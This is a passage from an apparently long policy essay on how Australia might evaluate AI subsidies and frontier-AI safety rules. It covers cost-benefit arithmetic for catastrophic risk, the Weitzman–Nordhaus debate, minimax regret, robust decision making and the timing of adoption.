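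This is a good reason not to reject AI subsidies in advance, but a weaker reason to approve any particular one, because success in steel or shipbuilding is weak evidence that subsidising a foreign-owned data centre would work. The strongest candidate would be a project whose knowledge is likely to spread, in a field where Australia already has skilled people. King suggests that Australia's opportunities are in building applications, given its record of exporting business software, but admits that this is an educated guess.

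Supporters also argue that data centres would give Australia bargaining power. The Strategist predicts that AI labs with a real presence in the country would pay more attention to Australian policy, work with the AI Safety Institute and help the defence and intelligence agencies. The argument has some merit, because a regulator can more easily fine a company that has staff and buildings in the country.

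But companies have bargaining power too. Before it builds, a company can threaten to go elsewhere, and once it has built, the government may hesitate to upset a large employer. Albanese said of the proposed standards that trying to legislate for every risk could mean Australia "missing out on investment altogether". He may be right, but his remark shows that a government hoping to attract data centres can also weaken the rules they have to follow.

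### Security as insurance

Ministers often justify AI subsidies on national security grounds. Economists can still assess these subsidies, though they are inclined not to. Paying extra for a local supplier is like paying an insurance premium, and a reviewer can ask how likely the disaster it insures against would have to be for the premium to be worth it.

Suppose that running a computing centre in Australia costs $40 million a year more than buying the same service from overseas. If foreign suppliers cut Australia off, the country would lose $2 billion, and the local centre would prevent half of that. The centre pays for itself if the chance of a cut-off is above 4 per cent a year, or once in 25 years:

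$40 million / $1 billion = 4%

A government might reasonably pay somewhat more than this, just as households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

The next step is to compare other policies. If a standby contract with a supplier in a second country cost $10 million a year and would prevent $800 million of the loss, it would pay for itself at a yearly risk of 1.25 per cent. Choosing the local centre instead would cost another $30 million a year and prevent another $200 million of the loss, which is worth it only if the yearly risk is above 15 per cent. A minister who looked only at the first calculation might choose the wrong policy.

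The Productivity Commission has done similar work on other goods. In a speech, de Fontenay (2022) reduced the Commission's study of supply chains to two questions: where is there a risk, and where is nobody managing it adequately? *Vulnerable supply chains* found that only a small fraction of Australia's imports were vulnerable to serious disruption. *Guardrails for modern industry policy* (2025) extends the approach to national security, with communications hardware as a case study. The latest Trade and Assistance Review compares stockpiles, domestic production and stronger trading relationships as ways to reduce the risk to fuel supplies, each with its own cost.

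A reviewer of AI industrial policy must first establish what Australia could lose access to. When the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, an Australian data centre running them would not have helped, because the company could no longer offer them. A local data centre would help if an undersea cable were damaged. To secure access to models, King prefers agreements with allied "middle powers" and opposes paying for an expensive Australian model that duplicates existing ones. Agreements are cheaper, but they depend on the other countries honouring them.

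### What a reviewer can't measure

Some of these numbers will always be guesses. Nobody has a good estimate of how much influence over OpenAI Australia would gain from a data centre in Melbourne. Spillovers usually become visible only years later, when researchers can trace where a company's former staff went. The Commission has tried several methods of predicting which industries will suit Australia in the long run, and it acknowledged in its Senate submission that they all run into difficulties. It therefore recommended publishing the predictions and deciding in advance what would happen if they were wrong.

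Existing review bodies can also be reluctant to judge programs using the numbers they have. When the Commission published its 2024 review of industry support, its deputy chair, Alex Robson, told Capital Brief that it did not assess whether the programs were "good or bad". That is defensible for an annual count of spending, but someone still has to assess the programs.

Even so, a body like the Commission is much better suited to this job than to judging safety rules. The most a bad subsidy can waste is roughly the money, power and labour that went into it, so a reviewer who is unsure about additionality can still estimate the maximum loss. Governments also make many such deals, and each one provides evidence for judging the next. A reviewer who assumed that half of a group of data centres depended on their grants can check five years later where the rejected applicants built theirs. If a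 safety rule is meant to prevent a rare disaster, five years without one could mean that the rule worked or that no disaster would have happened anyway.

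## Cost-benefit analysis when a catastrophe dominates the sum

The loss that a safety rule for frontier AI might prevent could include the whole population. The test for such a rule is still simple. It pays if:

reduction in probability × loss > cost

Officials can estimate the cost of a rule and put a rough value on the loss. The reduction in probability is much harder, since nobody can observe it. (Sums are in Australian dollars unless marked US$.)

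### The break-even probability

A reviewer who doesn't know how much a rule reduces a risk can still work out how much it would need to reduce it to justify its cost. This break-even probability is the cost of the rule divided by the loss from the catastrophe.

The loss depends on the value of a statistical life, which the Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026) puts at $5.87 million. This value measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $58.70 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $5.87 million to prevent one death on average. Researchers estimate these amounts from surveys, sales of safety products and the pay that workers give up for safer jobs. According to Abelson's *The value of life revisited* (2024), the Australian figure began as $3.5 million, which the government adopted in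 2008 from a report it had commissioned from Abelson.

For 27 million Australians, the loss comes to about $158 trillion. A rule that costs $1 billion a year therefore breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of losing everyone by 6.3 in a million:

$1 billion / $158 trillion ≈ 0.0000063

That looks like an easy target, but the result depends almost entirely on a number that nobody knows.

| Cut in the yearly probability | Value per year |
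|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $158 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $158 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | $158,000 |

The $1 billion rule's benefits far exceed its cost in the top row of the table, but are worth only a small fraction of its cost in the bottom row.

The $158 trillion figure is also rough. It is about 59 times Australia's GDP, so the country could never pay it, and it makes sense only for valuing small changes in risk. The official value of a life conventionally applies to a young adult with at least 40 years to live. Officials value a year of life at $253,000 and discount later years at 3 per cent, so a person with ten years left would count for about $2.2 million. Adjusting for age might lower the total considerably. But halving the loss would only double the break-even probability, to about 13 in a million, while estimates of the rule's effect could differ by a factor of thousands.

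### What official guidance offers

The Australian guidance includes a worked example in which a workplace safety rule prevents 24 deaths over nine years and produces a net benefit of $85.7 million. The Office of Impact Analysis tells officials to test such results by changing the compliance costs and the number of lives saved, rather than making arbitrary changes to the value of life or the discount rate. An official who followed this advice for an AI catastrophe would reproduce the table above, but the guidance doesn't explain how to choose a row.

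American guidance goes a little further. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's manual for analysing regulations, recommends a break-even calculation when an agency can't quantify an important benefit. It suggests asking experts for probabilities when data are missing, and tells agencies to discount future effects at 3 and 7 per cent a year.

President Biden's administration replaced it in November 2023 with a version that lowered the main discount rate to 2 per cent. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the new version and bring back the old one.

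The change in discount rate matters most for distant disasters. Preventing $100 of damage in fifty years is worth about $37 today at 2 per cent, but only $3 at 7 per cent. For damage in ten years, the figures are $82 and $51. The withdrawal therefore weakened the case for preventing slow catastrophes, such as the later effects of climate change, much more than the case for preventing an AI disaster in the next decade. Neither rate helps an official estimate whether an AI rule cuts the risk by one in a thousand or one in a billion.

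### The dismal theorem

For some catastrophes, the expected loss may not be a finite number. The table uses an invented example to show how this can happen. In both halves, each disaster is ten times as large as the one above it, but the probabilities fall faster in one half than in the other.

| Loss | Probability falls slowly | Expected loss | Probability falls quickly | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
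| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 10 million | $10 million |
| $1,000 trillion | 1 in 1 million | $1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | $1 million |

If the probabilities fall quickly, the total levels off at about $1.1 billion, so a reviewer can ignore the largest disasters. But if the probabilities fall slowly, the total keeps growing by $1 billion with every further row.

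The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary uncertainty can produce this result. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called it the dismal theorem. The argument has four steps:

1. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer. On a standard assumption, losing 90 per cent of your income makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable to you.
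2. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary. Researchers have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, which include few or no extreme disasters.
3. If they knew the spread, the outcomes might follow a bell curve, on which extreme disasters are vanishingly rare. Since they don't, they have to average over many possible bell curves, some of them very wide. The averaged curve has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.
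4. Suppose each step towards a worse disaster cuts people's consumption by the same proportion. The value of an extra dollar then grows exponentially with each step, while the probability falls more slowly. The product keeps growing, so there is no limit to what people today should give up for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future.

More data would make the extremes look less likely, but no finite amount removes the problem.

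Weitzman made the answer finite by setting a floor below which consumption could not fall. He based the floor on something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the floor is 1 per cent of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1 per cent. The result therefore depends on the value of civilisation, which nobody can estimate well.

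### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, accepted the mathematics but thought it applied to few real problems. He called the conditions for the theorem "limited" in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and set out his objections at more length in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

A fat tail makes the total infinite only if it is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. Both columns of probabilities in the invented table are technically fat-tailed, but one gives a finite total.

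The theorem also assumes that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. Nordhaus gave the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for US$10 trillion. If extinction is infinitely bad, the world should pay even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros, but no society behaves this way. He preferred to treat such a disaster as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as officials put a finite value on a life.

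The theorem leaves out policy. His most useful point for AI is that if no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, their enormous expected cost is irrelevant to the choice between policies. Likewise, a frightening estimate of the risk from AI supports a reporting duty only if the duty would reduce that risk.

Weitzman had already answered Nordhaus's earlier criticisms in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He noted that Nordhaus used the same type of utility function in his own climate models, so if it gave absurd results for extreme disasters, those models were unreliable for such disasters too.

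Nordhaus seems right that the theorem can't justify unlimited spending. A weaker form of Weitzman's warning still holds, because any finite answer may depend heavily on where the analyst puts the limit. Nordhaus also checked the theorem against past collapses in consumption and found that the tail of the distribution was not fat enough for it to apply. Nobody can make that check for advanced AI, which has no comparable history.

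### What ordinary valuations would support

Some advocates of spending more to prevent catastrophes are longtermists, who care especially about the many future generations that might never exist. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments don't need to adopt this view to justify spending more. Voters would reject the sacrifices it could require, they say, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do now.

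Their example is a US$400 billion package for the United States, spread over ten years. They assume that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation runs as follows:

- With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe.
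- For 330 million Americans, a cut of 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 lives on average.
- At US$7 million a life, the bottom of the US transport department's range, those lives are worth US$1.27 trillion.
- Discounting for ten years at 7 per cent reduces this to US$646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

Most of these choices are cautious. With the department's main value of US$11.8 million, a 3 per cent discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive.

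The 0.1-point estimate is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit the current evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes their belief clear, but it isn't a measurement. On the cautious assumptions, the package would break even at about 0.06 points, which leaves only a modest margin. The package is also mainly a plan for pandemics, with up to US$10 billion for AI safety and governance, so the total is little help in judging whether any particular AI rule is worthwhile.

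### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) compared the risk from AI with the COVID-19 pandemic. Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones valued a life at US$10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth US$100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person.

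His model has to assume how well the money works. In the main case:

- AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, once, in about ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or the spending barely reduced it.

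These percentages look far too high on the ordinary test. At US$10 million a life, cutting everyone's risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth about US$33,000 a person, but spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about US$134,000 a person. The March 2025 version of the model seems to measure the value of life in years of income but the spending as a share of ten years' income, which understates the cost tenfold. With consistent units, even the first dollar of spending in the main case would return less than 50 cents.

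Safety spending can still be worthwhile. Jones's simpler calculation still holds: people should be willing to pay about 12 per cent of GDP a year for ten years if that removed the whole 1 per cent risk. The disagreement is about how much spending reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that US$400 billion cuts it by 0.1 percentage points, while Jones assumes that a year of American GDP, about US$28 trillion, cuts it by 0.25 points. Per dollar, Shulman and Thornley's package is nearly 30 times as effective. Their package covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, which may explain some of the difference, but neither estimate comes from data. The first few billion dollars of safety work could also achieve much more per dollar than a program the size of the whole economy would on average.

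### The benefits a rule might delay

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that the benefits lost by holding back AI outweigh the risk. Such losses should be counted in a rule's cost. The Productivity Commission expects AI to add $116 billion to yearly GDP. If the $1 billion rule also reduced that gain by 1 per cent, its cost would rise to about $2.2 billion a year, and its break-even probability to about 14 in a million. If it reduced the gain by 10 per cent, it would have to cut the yearly risk by about 80 in a million to break even.

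Lost medical advances could matter even more. If the rule delayed treatments that would have saved 200 Australian lives a year, its yearly cost would rise by almost $1.2 billion.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) contains the most careful treatment of this trade-off. In one of its models, society can adopt an AI that raises economic growth from 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent, but might immediately kill everyone. The highest risk worth accepting depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

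| How quickly extra income loses value | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The first row would justify a very large gamble, though Jones finds its treatment of infinite income unappealing. In the other rows, even infinite wealth isn't worth much risk, because a very rich person gains little from another dollar and can lose everything. But when AI halves the death rate and doubles life expectancy to 200 years, people should accept a risk of more than one in four, because they are risking years of life to gain more of them.

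This supports McGinnis if AI would greatly extend lives and the risk is small. But Jones compares using the AI with never using it, and few safety rules would prevent its use forever. A duty to test a model before release might delay a cure by a month, which does far less harm than losing it forever. Jones also notes that it may be best to wait until researchers have made the AI safer. He counts a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, although many people would consider extinction much worse.

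Delay can have risks of its own. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026), Gan writes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner have shown that faster technological development can lower total risk if staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous.

### Who should give up the computing power?

Gan asks whether an AI company that must put more computing power into safety research should take that power from its customers or from the research that makes its models more capable. This is a narrower question than whether safety is worth its cost.

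In Gan's starting scenario, the company gives 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. AI goes from automating programmers to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. A regulator wants to lower that chance, but limits how much service customers lose and won't delay any advance by more than a year.

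Taking computing power from customers doesn't change when new models are released. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free when the research ends. Taking power from customers is therefore the smaller loss if most of the power used for research could serve them as soon as it is free. If the company couldn't easily switch that power to customers, slowing the research is the smaller loss.

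If customers give up about two months' worth of services and the company does most of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent with a lower starting risk. Gan describes these figures as a conditional scenario, not a forecast, and they depend on how quickly safety research produces results.

More usefully, the choice between the two sources is the same at both levels of risk, so people who disagree about the danger could still agree on the cheapest way to reduce it. But the choice depends on how a company uses its computing power. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, slowing capability research is the cheaper of the two. A regulator would need such figures from every company, but they are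 much easier to obtain than the probability of extinction.

### Can an invented number justify any rule?

The strongest objection to this arithmetic is that it seems to justify any rule. A minister who wants a rule that costs $1 billion can make it appear to be worth $1.6 billion just by asserting that it cuts the yearly risk by 1 in 100,000, a claim that no evidence could disprove.

Opponents could claim, with equally little evidence, that the rule will drive AI development to a less careful country and raise the risk by 1 in 100,000. The rule would then do $1.6 billion of harm a year on top of its cost. Since both sides can argue this way, the argument can't settle whether the rule is worthwhile.

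Surveys of experts help only a little. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. That is some reason not to assume the risk is zero, but it doesn't show how much a rule would help.

The break-even probability is more useful when a reviewer compares it with the total risk. A rule can't remove more risk than there is.

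| Yearly risk without the rule | Share the $1 billion rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | More than all of it |

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential at 10 per cent over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 1,000 a year, close to the first row, although not every such disaster would kill everyone. To justify the rule, someone who shares Ord's view has to believe only that it removes 0.6 per cent of the danger, while someone who puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000 has to believe that it removes nearly two-thirds, which is implausible for a duty to file reports. Both still have to explain how the rule would work, and a reviewer can test parts of that explanation, such as whether evaluators would notice a dangerous ability and whether anyone could then stop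 the release.

A rule may also pass a cost-benefit test that leaves out the catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley note that their pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they prevented only pandemics like COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated US$16 trillion. The same approach could work for parts of an AI law. If security duties cost $50 million a year and prevent one $500 million cyberattack every ten years, they break even without counting any reduction in extinction risk. But this method will undervalue a rule whose main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. For such rules, some analysts prefer methods that don't need an agreed probability.

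### The small-country problem

Australia has few of the companies that build frontier AI, so its rules may barely change a global risk. Suppose strict rules worldwide would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which would be worth about $16 billion a year to Australians. If Australia's own rule achieved 1 per cent of that reduction, it would be worth $158 million a year. The $1 billion rule would then cost far more than its benefits were worth, while a simple reporting duty costing $20 million would easily pass the cost-benefit test.

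The 1 per cent depends on how companies respond. If a company tests its model to keep its Australian customers, the model becomes safer for everyone, so a small country can have a large effect. If the company withdraws instead, Australians lose the service and remain exposed to the risk. If California or the EU already requires the same tests, Australia's rule adds little safety, though it should also add little cost.

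Officials must also choose whose lives to count. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2023) makes deciding "whose costs and benefits count" the second step, before any effects are measured. About 1 in 300 of the world's people are Australian, so if officials valued everyone equally, the $158 million benefit would become about $48 billion, and almost any safety rule would pass. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 gave American agencies more room to count effects on people overseas, but the government has since withdrawn it. Australian taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for the whole world's safety, but if every country counts only its own citizens, they will all spend too little.

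Shulman and Thornley show that even the United States has this problem. On their cautious figures, a US$1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Sharing the effort is difficult because each country benefits from what the others do whether or not it contributes. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which groups had to invest together to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. When the players didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Governments know even less about where the danger from AI begins. Mengesha suggests that companies and governments file plans in advance for how they would respond to particular events,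 so that each can see what the others intend.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists haven't agreed on its probability. If courts accepted this, a country could no longer use its small share of the benefit as an excuse for inaction. It would still have to decide how much to spend, and Australia may get the best value from persuading larger countries to act. If $10 million a year of diplomacy made the global rules in the example 1 per cent more likely, it would be worth $158 million to Australians.

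## Choosing rules without agreed probabilities

A break-even probability settles an argument only when everyone's estimate falls on the same side of it. Estimates of the danger from frontier AI vary too widely for that to happen often. A reviewer can still compare policies, but has to show how the result depends on the method of comparison.

### One table, two answers

Suppose a government can have no rule for frontier AI, require developers to report incidents and let outsiders test their models, or ban the release of any model without a licence. It doesn't know whether it faces a benign world, where the models are safe enough without a rule, or a dangerous one, where they will cause a disaster unless somebody prevents it. The payoffs are invented and could be in billions of dollars.

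| Policy | Benign world | Dangerous world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | −1,000 | 900 |
| Reporting and outside testing | 95 | −400 | 300 |
| Licensing | 70 | −100 | 30 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's payoff and the payoff of the best policy in the same world. In the benign world, having no rule is best, so licensing has a regret of 100 − 70 = 30. In the dangerous world, licensing is best, so having no rule has a regret of 900. A reviewer who uses minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is licensing.

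This calculation doesn't use the probability of danger, so it would favor licensing whether that probability was one in two or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the government would be giving up 30 for almost no expected benefit.

Expected value weights each world by its probability. If p is the chance of danger, the policies are worth:

- No rule: 100 − 1,100p
- Reporting and outside testing: 95 − 495p
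- Licensing: 70 − 170p

Having no rule is best when the chance of danger is below about 0.8 per cent. Testing is best from there up to about 7.7 per cent, and licensing is best above that. Two experts who put the chance at 2 and 6 per cent therefore don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should choose testing.

Expected value treats a 1 in 100 chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 10, which many people would dispute if the loss was a catastrophe. Expected value also requires at least a rough probability. Minimax regret avoids both problems, but its answer depends on which policies are on the list, including ones that nobody should choose. Suppose a minister adds a crash program to speed up AI, worth 500 in the benign world and −2,000 in the dangerous one. Its largest regret is 1,900, so the reviewer rejects it. But the best result in the benign world is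 now 500, which raises the largest regret to 430 for licensing and 405 for testing. The reviewer therefore switches from licensing to testing, although neither policy has changed. A minister who disliked licensing could defeat it by adding a reckless option to the list.

A compromise is to agree on a range of probabilities. If everyone accepts that the chance of danger is between zero and 10 per cent, the reviewer can work out the most each policy could fall short of the best one within that range. Testing falls short by at most 7.5, licensing by 30 and having no rule by 63, so testing is a sensible choice for people who can't agree on a single probability. If the range went up to 20 per cent, testing could fall short by 40, and licensing would be the safer choice.

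### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve more than two possible worlds. Mengesha argues that plans built on a single forecast end in gridlock, when people can't agree on the forecast, or in overconfidence, when they can. Robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, replaces the forecast with hundreds or thousands of possible futures. It usually goes as follows:

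1. Decide what counts as an acceptable result.
2. List the policies, and the things that nobody can predict.
3. Simulate every policy in a wide range of futures, including some outside past experience.
4. Rank the policies by the share of futures in which they give an acceptable result.
5. Find the conditions in which each policy fails.
6. Redesign the policies to cope better, and show decision-makers the remaining trade-offs.

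The American government recently used this approach on the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people. The rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. Scientists expect a drier future but disagree on how likely each degree of drying is. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix E. DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains how the agency combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting water levels to create 1,200 futures running to 2060. The agency then simulated every option for the new rules in each future. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, which is ten feet above the level the dam needs to generate power.

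The most useful results were thresholds. The Supply Driven option would probably miss the Lake Powell goal if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) The driest ten-year period on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Anyone who thinks the future will be no wetter than the recent past can conclude, without assigning probabilities, that this option would probably fail.

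The analysis did not bring the seven states that share the river to a long-term agreement, even after four years of talks. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) therefore proposed a ten-year framework, with new operating rules about every two years. The rules must stay within fixed limits, such as releasing between 5 and 12 million acre-feet a year from Lake Powell. Officials must consult on further action if they expect the lake to fall below 3,500 feet. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced the final decision and the first set of rules on 21 August. Conservationists had welcomed the method. In comments published by Audubon (2026), a coalition praised the draft for no longer assuming that the river would soon recover.

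A reviewer could look for similar thresholds in the invented table. Outside testing cuts the loss in the dangerous world from 1,000 to 400. If it cut the loss to just 700, testing would have the highest expected value only when the chance of danger was between about 1.6 and 4 per cent. If it prevented less than 15 per cent of the loss, leaving more than 850, it would never be the best choice, however likely the disaster is. Evidence about how well testers find dangerous abilities would help show whether testing could meet that 15 per cent threshold.

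The Bureau had decades of flow records and a detailed model of the river. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI developers, attackers and regulators will behave. Counting futures can also reintroduce probabilities unnoticed, because the result depends on how many futures of each kind analysts write. If they write 900 mild futures and 100 disastrous ones, having no rule looks acceptable in 90 per cent of them. Reversing the numbers cuts that to 10 per cent. The Bureau reduced this problem by spreading its futures over a wide range of conditions and using the percentages mainly to rank options. A reviewer of AI policy would find it harder to tell whether the futures were evenly spread.

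### When waiting pays

The government can also put off the decision, although *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing advanced AI, warns that it may then be too late to govern the technology at all. Either choice can be hard to reverse. Companies that already hold licences may oppose ending licensing because it keeps newcomers out, and a catastrophe may be impossible to undo.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous. If disaster strikes, some of the industries using the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes disaster seem less likely, so the best policy is to start slowly and speed up as confidence grows.

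Their numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. They also assume that half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it after a disaster, with damage of between one and five times their output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. The more powerful technology should spread more slowly because it could do more damage, while a short delay only slightly reduces its very large long-term benefits.

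In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax would slow adoption but might not hold back the industries where a disaster would be worst, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of those industries until the risk is low enough. They stress that their results depend on their assumptions, including that people learn about the danger over time whether or not anyone uses the technology.

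*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2024), changes that assumption. If regulators find out about harms only when people use AI, slower adoption delays what they learn. In an invented example, AI brings benefits of 10 a year but does damage of 100 a year if it turns out to be harmful. Without learning, a government should allow it only if the chance of harm is below 10 per cent. If one year of full use would reveal the harm, and the government could then stop it, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent, counting just the first two years.

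Gans compares the best rate of adoption with what it would be if regulators couldn't learn anything. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How regulators learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real-world use | Speed up | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| From laboratory tests | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists make no change |

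A pessimist might speed up in order to run a small trial of something they would otherwise reject.

Acemoglu and Lensman worry that schools may be unable to give up chatbots that turn out to harm learning. Gans points out that laboratory tests can miss how people adapt. For instance, AI might weaken students' motivation at first but later give them better ways to learn. Both could be right, which suggests a trial in a few schools. But Gans mainly has in mind harms such as misinformation and job losses. Waiting for real-world use to reveal whether a model can help someone start a pandemic would be far too dangerous.

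In the invented table, suppose the government sets no rule until it gets a clear warning, then immediately introduces licensing. Licensing limits the loss to 100 if the warning comes in time; otherwise, the loss is 1,000.

| Chance of danger | Best policy if the government acts now | Chance of a timely warning needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Testing | 12% |
| 5% | Testing | 56% |
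| 10% | Licensing | 70% |

These figures overstate the case for waiting because they assume that a government that starts with testing can never tighten the rule. If it could also move from testing to licensing after a warning, the 56 per cent in the middle row would rise to 84 per cent. Reporting and testing should also make a timely warning more likely.

The Productivity Commission advised finishing the gap analyses before considering AI-specific law. The value of waiting depends on what officials would learn in the meantime. Gap analyses can improve a later rule, but officials learn almost nothing from them about what new models can do or how likely a disaster is. For scams, that gap in knowledge hardly matters, because the yearly losses show whether the problem is growing and governments can respond as it does. For frontier AI, waiting helps only if evidence arrives before the damage,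 as happened by chance in the Medicare incident.

### Describing disasters that haven't happened

Officials can watch only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that this is the main weakness of risk analysis for frontier AI. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios, including what could have prevented each disaster. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would then estimate each disaster's likelihood and cost. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the teams would repeat the process regularly.

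The idea resembles an exercise in American terrorism insurance, in which insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. A 2024 exercise described a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with wind from the south-west at 5 to 10 miles an hour. Insurers had to estimate the claims for property damage, lost business and workers' medical care. With that much detail, an insurer can check which of its customers are in the path of the fallout.

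The comparison works better for losses than for probabilities. The Atlanta question was what the bomb would cost insurers, not how likely it was. An Australian reviewer could similarly ask hospitals and electricity companies what they would lose if an AI agent shut down a particular system for a week. But underwriters have no past AI catastrophes to study, so their probabilities would still be guesses. Added detail can also mislead them, because it makes a story more convincing but less likely. Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, but that depends on whether underwriters are willing to assign very low probabilities to vivid stories.

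Researchers can act out some scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND study in which teams played attackers planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The result is weak evidence about today's models, but repeating the exercise with each new generation would show whether the danger was growing.

Companies and agencies could use the scenarios to write the advance response plans that Mengesha proposes. Companies could back these plans with bonds, which would make it costly to ignore a warning because a company would forfeit its bond if it failed to act when its own declared trigger was met.

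### Precaution and its critics

Some people think the possibility of catastrophe is enough reason to act. Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay could have irreversible consequences. This supports having some rule, but it doesn't show how strict the rule should be, since testing and licensing are both preventive measures.

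Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, has long criticised broad versions of the principle because regulation can create risks as well as remove them. He accepts a narrower version for catastrophes. As Carpenter and colleagues note, he argued in 2023 that regulatory policy must allow for uncertainty when nobody can assign probabilities. Sunstein thinks it can then make sense to choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome, a rule known as maximin, but he is wary of doing so when it would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains. In the table, licensing has the least bad worst outcome, at −100 compared with −400 and −1,000 for the other options, so it is the maximin choice.

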